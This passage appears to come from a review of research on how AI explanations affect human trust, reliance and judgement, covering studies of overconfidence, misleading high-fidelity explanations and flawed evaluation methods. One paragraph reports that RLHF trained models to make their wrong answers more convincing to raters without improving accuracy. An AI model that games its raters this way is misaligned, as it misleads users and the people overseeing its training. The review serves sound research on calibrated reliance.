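For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and took the most likely option as its answer. They then had the model write an explanation for that answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right, which the researchers could compare with the model's own probability. In an invented example from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and the reader gives it 95%.

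People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

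The choice of questions may partly account for the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too confident whatever the explanation said. But the choice of questions can't account for the effect of length, because short and long explanations went with the same kinds of question.

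Tone has a subtler effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step explanation of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Most of the explanations contained a planted error. The model's verdict matched the accepted answer in half the cases.

| Error in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
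|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people failed to report a missing step, even though the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they have to work out for themselves what an explanation has left out. Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning that models produced without tampering.

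The researchers also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". A confident tone cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one. Confident wording therefore seems to have made people less critical of the reasoning, though it had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Some of the drop in reports may come from fewer false alarms, since people sometimes reported errors in sound reasoning.

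Park and colleagues conclude that users often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but invented details lowered trust by one point on a seven-point scale, so the flaws clearly mattered too. People who agreed with a verdict were also less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made them careless, or finding an error may have made them disagree.

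### The effort of checking

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that many people barely look at explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion. For most participants, the suggestion came with a feature attribution.

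In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the opposite of what the AI suggested. The researchers meant this as an attention check, and 87% of participants failed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably overstates how many people skipped the text. The hidden instruction was to give a plainly wrong answer in the easiest task, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them. Some people may have read the instruction and sensibly ignored it.

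When the AI agreed with them, participants also took about half as long to make their final choice, since they had less to decide. This means people are least likely to read an explanation closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Skipping the explanations did not seem to hurt participants' accuracy much. They improved from 65.5% correct alone to 72.3% with the AI. The AI was right on 73% of the tasks, so copying its answer every time would have worked just as well. Final choices made in less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20. The quick choices were probably easier, but there is no sign that reading for longer helped.

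Bansal and colleagues found similar habits when they analysed a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Of the people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster. On the LSAT, where checking an argument takes longer, 2% mentioned checking.

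*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory that overreliance on AI results from how people weigh effort. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, and both are hard, people tend to accept the AI's answer without doing either. On this theory, overreliance has more to do with explanations that save readers no work than with gullibility.

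### When users cannot check the answer

Effort doesn't help people who have no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sadeghi and colleagues created this situation with a fake AI system whose predictions were random. Each of the 162 participants did eight prediction tasks on two of three topics: whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, and whether water was safe to drink. The researchers picked cases without obvious clues, and the system was right on half of them.

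One group saw only the system's predictions. The other also saw explanations, which a separate program had made as persuasive as possible. The program looked for similar cases in real data and reported, for instance, that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported the prediction, it left out the percentage and gave a counterfactual instead. The program chose true facts that supported whatever the system predicted.

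When people initially disagreed with the system, explanations roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a fourfold increase. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more.

Sadeghi and colleagues expected explanations to influence people most when they were unsure of their own answers. Explanations raised the rate of switching from about 71% to 87% among the least confident people, and from about 10% to 14% among the most confident. The difference between these two effects was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also had no easy tasks for comparison. It therefore shows that explanations can mislead people who can't check the answer, but not that they mislead these people more than others.

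An explanation can also hide what the user would most like to check. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail. They asked 47 law students which information such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had previously been to jail or failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

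Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of the model, and said whether they trusted it enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
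| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too wide to dismiss. Students whose explanation included race and gender trusted the model about as little as those who saw the model itself, so simply having an explanation can't account for the gap.

All three explanations gave the same output as the model in at least 97% of cases. Researchers call this proportion the explanation's fidelity. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful whenever one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model rejects everyone from a certain ethnic group, all of whom live in the north of a city, and nobody else lives there. The rule "reject everyone from the north" would match all of the model's decisions, a fidelity of 100%, without mentioning ethnicity.

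However closely the students read, they couldn't have found race in an explanation that left it out. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but they couldn't tell from this what was missing. Six other students could ask for different explanations, including ones that broke down the model's decisions by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this approach works, but these students at least had a way to find the problem.

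### A biased model in the hospital

Experts can also miss a fault that an explanation does reveal. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real cases of acute respiratory failure and diagnosed each patient. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

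Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high rating for pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in older patients. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, clinicians who saw the heatmaps regained only 2.3 of the lost points, which was not statistically significant.

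In this experiment, the wrong predictions alone harmed the doctors' diagnoses, and adding heatmaps did not undo the harm. The result is easy to misremember as evidence that explanations make people trust a biased model. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not how. A doctor who saw highlighted bones would have had to realise that the model was using them to estimate the patient's age, and that this estimate determined its diagnosis.

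### More confidence, no more accuracy

When an AI shows its answer and explanation together, it is hard to tell which changed the user's mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed the answer first and the explanation afterwards in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern of shapes with a missing panel. Participants chose an answer on their own, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a written justification from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model.

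| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and the explanation may not have caused all of it. People might grow surer of an answer simply by considering it again, and no group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation.

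Cohen and colleagues followed this with two larger experiments in which the AI was right on six questions out of ten. On visual puzzles, people with a written explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. With 20 people in each group, the differences between the types of help fell just short of statistical significance.

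On LSAT questions the result was reversed. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question more easily than they can compare a description of a visual pattern with the pattern. If so, a fluent explanation is most dangerous when readers can't easily check it.

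In their experiment on loan applications, He and colleagues tested whether users find an explanation's weak points when they can question it. Some participants chose between several kinds of explanation on a dashboard, while others asked for explanations in a conversation. In one version of the conversation, a language model answered questions that participants phrased in their own words.

People understood the system slightly better and trusted it more with the conversational interface than with the dashboard. But they over-relied on the AI with both, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that both interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but the experiment compared interfaces and didn't isolate the illusion's effect, so the language model's fluency could be the cause instead.

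### Should designers aim for plausibility?

Many developers of explanation methods treat plausibility as a goal. They often measure it without asking any users, by comparing an explanation with one a person has made. For an X-ray, a doctor might outline the region that matters for the diagnosis. The developer then divides the area where the outline and the explanation's heatmap overlap by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

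*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that developers should stop using plausibility scores to choose or improve explanation methods. It cites a review of papers that introduced a new explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

The case against plausibility proceeds by answering the reasons people give for it:

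- Plausible explanations are easy to understand. But an explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible, as when it shows clearly that a model looked in the wrong place.
- They make a model transparent. But a plausibility score compares an explanation with human opinion, so it adds no information about the model.
- They increase trust. But they do so for wrong answers too, and users who discover this may lose trust in the whole system.
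- People judge one another's explanations by how plausible they are. But people and machines decide in different ways, so a human explanation is not the right answer for a machine's explanation to match.
- They show that a model has learned to use the same features as people. This may be a good reason to improve the model, but it is no reason to prefer one method of explaining it over another.
- They indicate that a prediction is right. But nothing in the usual methods ensures that wrong predictions get less plausible explanations.

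For the biased pneumonia model, a faithful heatmap would mark the bones and score badly against a doctor's outline of the lungs. A heatmap that marked the lungs would score higher, so a developer who chose the method by its score would choose the one that hid the bias.

A defender of plausibility can reasonably reply that nobody needs to choose between plausibility and faithfulness, because a model usually has many explanations that are about equally faithful. It makes sense to choose the one people find most convincing, since they will ignore an explanation that strikes them as strange. The clinicians got little or no benefit from heatmaps that exposed the bias, so faithfulness alone is not enough.

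This reply works only if developers can measure faithfulness well, and the bail experiment gives reason to doubt that they can. All three of its explanations had high fidelity, yet the most convincing one was the most misleading. Users do need to be able to make sense of an explanation, but they can do that without finding it convincing.

Both sides can agree that explanations should seem more plausible when the answer is right than when it is wrong, because that difference helps users judge the answer. The paper recommends strengthening this link between plausibility and the quality of decisions. On this view, a developer helps users by making the explanations of wrong answers less convincing, not by making every explanation more convincing by the same amount.

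The usual way of training language models can make their wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and the developer trains the model to produce responses that would get higher ratings. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, which probably helps explain why chatbots rarely give an answer without an explanation. If raters can't spot an error, the training also rewards a response that makes the error convincing.

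In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people more likely to accept models' mistakes without making the models better at the tasks. Participants judged responses from models before and after this training on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs to solve set problems. The proportion of wrong responses that people judged to be right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Participants had only a few minutes for each response, so more time might have reduced the effect, but ordinary users are often in a hurry too. The researchers used a standard training method that rewarded whatever raters approved of, and did not set out to train a deceptive model.

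## When explanations confuse users or impair their judgement

An explanation can do harm even if it persuades nobody. A loan officer may be so busy reading scores that he misses an obvious mistake in the application. He may glance at the longest bar in a chart, decide that he understands, and read no further. If two methods explain the same rejection differently, he may not know which to use. If an explanation is false, he may remember it and apply it to later applicants.

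Researchers have reported all four problems, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Two of the main papers claim more than their results support.

### A visible model and its worst mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features and added a fixed amount for each, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

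In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers made up the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its price was far too high.

People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But for an unusual apartment that the models overpriced, people who could see how either model worked stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth.

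Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was a factor, with the numbers on the screen distracting people from the apartment itself. They also suggest that people stayed close to their own earlier guesses. Those who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower and then gave a lower estimate themselves.

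They proposed both ideas after a third experiment, designed to measure how far people move their estimates towards a model's advice. Participants estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and seeing inside the model no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. To test their explanation, the researchers ran a fourth experiment without these initial estimates, and seeing inside the model again made people worse at correcting the mistake. Half of the participants also saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, seeing inside the model made no significant difference.

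The harm is fairly well established, since it appeared in three of four experiments, but I am not confident that overload caused it.

If too many numbers were the problem, the mistake should have been noticeably harder to catch with the eight-feature model than with the two-feature model, which displayed very few, but it wasn't. The warning doesn't settle the matter either, because it also included an instruction to take the odd layout into account. It could have worked just as well on people who had noticed the third bathroom but deferred to a formula that seemed to cover it.

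Longer explanations take longer to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for choosing an alien's meals or medicines, a subject nobody knew beforehand. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined term added about six seconds. People were faster when the rules spelled out a definition in full than when they had to look it up by name.

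None of this had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could cope with a complicated explanation by taking longer, which a busy user may be unable to do. The researchers also excluded nearly 60% of their 900 recruits, almost all for failing practice questions, and those were probably the people a long explanation would confuse most.

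### Details that unsettle users

Extra detail can also upset a user's mental model. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a gauge that moved between negative and positive as people wrote about an emotional experience. The software added up the weights of the words it recognised from a list of 600. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its weight.

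The title quotes a student who had assumed the gauge compared the number of positive and negative words. The colours didn't fit this theory, because one strong word such as "angry" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

Springer and Whittaker then had 41 people use one version or the other online. Among people who saw only the gauge, the more they disagreed with its assessment of their writing, the less accurate they rated it (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw coloured words, this link almost disappeared (−0.18). Compared with the gauge alone, the version with colours got lower accuracy ratings from people who agreed with its assessment and higher ratings from people who disagreed.

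The lower ratings may have been justified. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the system treat "thrilled" as very positive. Anyone who learns that a system ignores the word "not" should think less of it, even if its overall prediction is right. The higher ratings are more worrying, because the gauge had misjudged these people's writing and the colours seem to have led them to excuse the error.

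Users can also lose confidence in a system because of a correct detail. Springer and Whittaker report in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) that several students were puzzled when the software coloured the word "I" as slightly negative, which looked to them like an error. The software had learned this weight from thousands of diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods, and other research links frequent use of "I" to depression. Such reactions could lead to underreliance, although a dozen interviews can't show how often that happens.

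In the same paper, 74 people tried both the version with coloured words and the plain gauge. Beforehand they expected the coloured words to make the system slightly more accurate, but afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which version they would use again. Thirteen called the colours distracting, yet workload scores on a standard questionnaire didn't differ between the versions. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge wrongly thought it considered the context of the whole text, so leaving out the explanation had let them overestimate the system.

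### Stopping at a good-enough answer

Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's term for the way people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. They tend to choose an option that meets their standards rather than compare every option, which Simon called satisficing. For example, a diner might order the most popular dish without reading the rest of the menu, and will probably get a good meal. Satisficing causes trouble when the answer that looks good enough is wrong.

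Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, argue that explanations encourage this kind of early stopping. They asked 119 people with machine learning experience five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted income from census data. The data contained two of the planted faults from Kaur's 2020 study of data scientists.

Participants were divided into five groups of 22 to 25.

 

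One group received the data and a model in an ordinary programming notebook, and had to find or write the code for any charts they wanted. Two groups received ready-made charts, either from a GAM or from SHAP, as in the 2020 study. The last two used interactive tools from Microsoft and Google, which let them edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

| What participants used | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
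|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive tool | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's interactive tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

People with ready-made charts took about a fifth as long as the notebook group and scored 15 to 17 percentage points lower. People with interactive tools were just as quick and no more accurate, although Kaur and colleagues had hoped the tools would make them slow down and think. These participants also found the work harder, and some described the screens as stressful or burdensome.

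A participant who didn't care about the task would also have been quick and inaccurate, and everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did. Kaur and colleagues tried to identify satisficing from the kinds of answer people chose. Each question had five options:

- one accurate answer;
- one that was both accurate and plausible;
- two that were plausible but wrong;
- one that was simply wrong.

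A satisficer, who settles for a good-enough answer, should prefer the plausible options. Across the four groups with charts or tools, 60% of answers were plausible, the same rate as random choice would give, because three of the five options were plausible. These groups scored 41% to 44%, close to the 40% expected from random choice.

The participants probably weren't all guessing. They chose the simply wrong option 15% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from chance, and Kaur and colleagues report that many of their errors matched whatever looked most obvious in the charts. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the poor performance came from satisficing and how much from a lack of interest.

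The notebook group had some explanations too. Its members could open hints, which included code for some charts and, for at least one question, the same kind of chart that the other groups saw automatically. They opened three of the five hints on average. They also read more documentation and wrote more code, which accounts for some of their extra time. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing explanations that people had to work for with explanations they received at once. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that people would do better with no explanation at all.

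### When two explanations disagree

Two attribution methods can rank the same features differently even when both are correct. Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each £1,000 of debt. An applicant has one more missed payment than average and £10,000 more debt.

- A gradient method measures how quickly the output changes as a feature increases. It gives missed payments a score of 3 and debt a score of 1.
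- SHAP measures how far each feature moves the output from the average. It gives missed payments 3 × 1 = 3 and debt 1 × 10 = 10.

One explanation ranks missed payments first and the other ranks debt first. The signs can differ too. If the applicant owed £10,000 less than average, the gradient for debt would still be +1, because more debt means more risk, but her SHAP score for debt would be −10, because her low debt reduced her risk. The methods measure different things, but a user who sees only two bar charts will naturally think one of them must be wrong.

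Many methods also rely on approximations when models are complicated, and these approximations can go wrong in different ways. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations disagree. The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. Their simplest measure takes the top *k* features from each explanation and calculates the proportion they share:

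feature agreement = number of features in both lists ÷ *k*

Two top-five lists that share four features score 4/5, or 0.8. A stricter measure counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure for their top 11 words.

Agreement was higher for a model that assessed criminal defendants, but that model had only seven features. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so the simple measure of overlap could never fall below 0.6. On photographs, however, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of each image in nearly the same order.

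Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant model to find out how people handle disagreement between explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was. For another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better.

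Choosing explanations by intuition largely defeats their purpose, because a faithful explanation may look wrong if the model has learned something unexpected or improper.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements in their everyday work or had no way to resolve them, but only 14 people responded. Seven had a favourite method or a personal rule of thumb, and five didn't know what to do. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

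The study didn't compare people who saw two explanations with people who saw one or none, so it can't show whether disagreement leads to worse decisions. Disagreement might sometimes help, since a user who sees only one explanation has no warning that another method would give a different one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This could spare users some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and users would then lose disagreement as a useful warning.

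### Learning something false

People often use AI to learn about unfamiliar subjects, and they may remember a bad explanation after they stop using the system. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 160 online participants, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

Participants first classified six photographs alone. They then classified 12 more, either alone or with one of three kinds of help: the AI's answer, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the incorrect explanations on request, justifying the right answer with features of a different style. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described each style in writing. A language model scored these descriptions, and its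 scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help during the main task | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the test results don't support this. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as those who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than those who had worked alone. They scored nine points below the people who had seen correct explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

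Spitzer and colleagues also point to the sharp drop in accuracy once the AI was removed. Accuracy fell by about 23 points both for people who had seen incorrect explanations and for people who had seen no explanations, so most of the drop probably came from losing an assistant that was always right.

The written descriptions are better evidence of false learning. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored about eight points lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers, a significant difference. It seems they picked up some false ideas about the styles but could still recognise many of the buildings, perhaps because they had also seen 12 photographs with the right answers.

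With only six photographs in the final test, a moderate loss of skill would have been easy to miss. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the false ideas would have lasted until the next day.

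## Why ratings and prediction tasks are poor guides to performance

A bank could test whether explanations help its loan officers by giving explanations to some officers but not others, then waiting a few years to see which loans go bad. Few researchers have the time or money for this, so they take shortcuts. One is to ask people to rate an explanation, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The other is to give people a proxy task, in which they usually have to predict the AI's output instead of making the real decision.

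Ratings measure whether people like an explanation and feel they understand it, though that feeling may be an illusion of explanatory depth. Prediction tasks measure whether people know what the system will do, which is a large part of a good mental model.

Ratings and prediction tasks don't measure whether people make better decisions. A loan officer may rate an explanation highly because it makes a bad recommendation look sensible. He may also correctly predict that the system will reject every self-employed applicant without knowing which of them would have repaid. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments on apartment prices, people who could see inside the simpler model were the best at predicting its prices, but they were worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

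### Judging the fat on a plate

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both shortcuts against a real decision. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly. It had two ways of explaining itself, and participants saw each for half of the plates:

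- Examples: four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar.
- Ingredients: a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

The paper describes the ingredient lists as rule-based explanations, although participants saw only the ingredients and had to supply the rule themselves. Both the ingredient lists and the examples could expose a mistake. For instance, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, its four examples showed the wrong dish.

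In the proxy task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred examples | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
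| Correct when the AI was wrong, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

Trust followed the same pattern as preference. In the proxy task, 58% trusted the AI more when it gave examples, but in the real task 65% trusted it more when it listed ingredients.

Either prediction scores or ratings could mislead a designer. A designer could not have told from the prediction scores that one kind of explanation would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. In the real task, people rated the ingredient lists more highly but caught fewer mistakes with them.

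Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from effort. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they preferred the kind that took less thought. In the real task, they could accept the AI's answer without studying the explanation. The researchers suspect that many did so when they saw an ingredient list, and that some thought the AI was an expert because its explanation looked demanding.

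The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are easy to overstate.

The experiment compared only two designs, so even a useless rating would have a 50% chance of favouring the better one. In the proxy task, the ratings did favour examples, which turned out to be the safer choice. Ratings and performance also both supported giving explanations over giving none. In the real task, explanations raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can mislead, but not that people generally prefer designs that harm their performance.

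People did better with examples than with ingredient lists only when the AI was wrong. When it was right, they did about equally well with examples (78%) and ingredient lists (81%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people caught the AI's mistakes without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the examples helped or the ingredient lists did harm.

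The two tasks also differed in that only people in the proxy task saw the true fat content. They scored 64%, but since the AI was right 75% of the time, they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would give the true answer.

### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to say what they were thinking as they did the real task in a lab with both kinds of explanation. Researchers often use this method, called thinking aloud, to learn why people behave as they do.

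Participants' opinions matched those from the proxy task. Eight of the 11 participants preferred examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Several said the ingredient lists made them think harder.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking changed how people worked. Participants who have to comment on an explanation in the lab must read it first, even if they might have skipped it at home. Chromik's study of Shapley scores offers some support for this, since people who worked with a moderator spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations as people who worked alone.

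Buçinca and colleagues had no group that did the task silently in the lab. Their 11 think-aloud participants differed from the online workers in education and surroundings, and may have preferred examples for those reasons. It is reasonable to suspect that thinking aloud had an effect, but the study did not test this. It is still wise to treat think-aloud comments as evidence of what people can do with an explanation when they pay attention, and to check separately whether they normally do.

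### Explanations that say nothing

Another way to test ratings is to give people a placebic explanation, which adds no relevant information. If people rate it as highly as a real one, their ratings can't be measuring what they learned.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which a researcher asked to use a library copier ahead of other people. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". People were less willing to accept an empty reason when the favour was larger.

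This result is famous but less secure than its fame suggests. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations, many of them uncritical. However, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, questioned whether people had agreed without thinking. In its first study, with 82 people, the kind of reason affected how many agreed, so they must have been listening.

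Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group learned that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and saw a certainty level for each recommendation.

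Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people in a group, this result is only suggestive, and Eiband and colleagues present it that way. One of the empty explanations also included an assurance that people would get the best result by following the recommendation, since the algorithm had calculated it. That assurance might persuade someone to choose the salad even if they ignored the reason given.

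Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. Otherwise they can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to getting one.

### Forks, pins and pensions

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, followed this advice in a chess experiment. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with advice from an AI agent, then tried five more without it. Each puzzle involved a fork, which attacks two pieces at once, or a pin, which stops a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the recommended move. One group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

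The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and accuracy:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle took at least two moves, so someone who solved it without a mistake in 50 seconds scored 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1.

| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had seen informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen empty ones. They also scored higher than people who had seen no explanations, but that difference was not significant. Ratings of the practice section, the agent and the power of its explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

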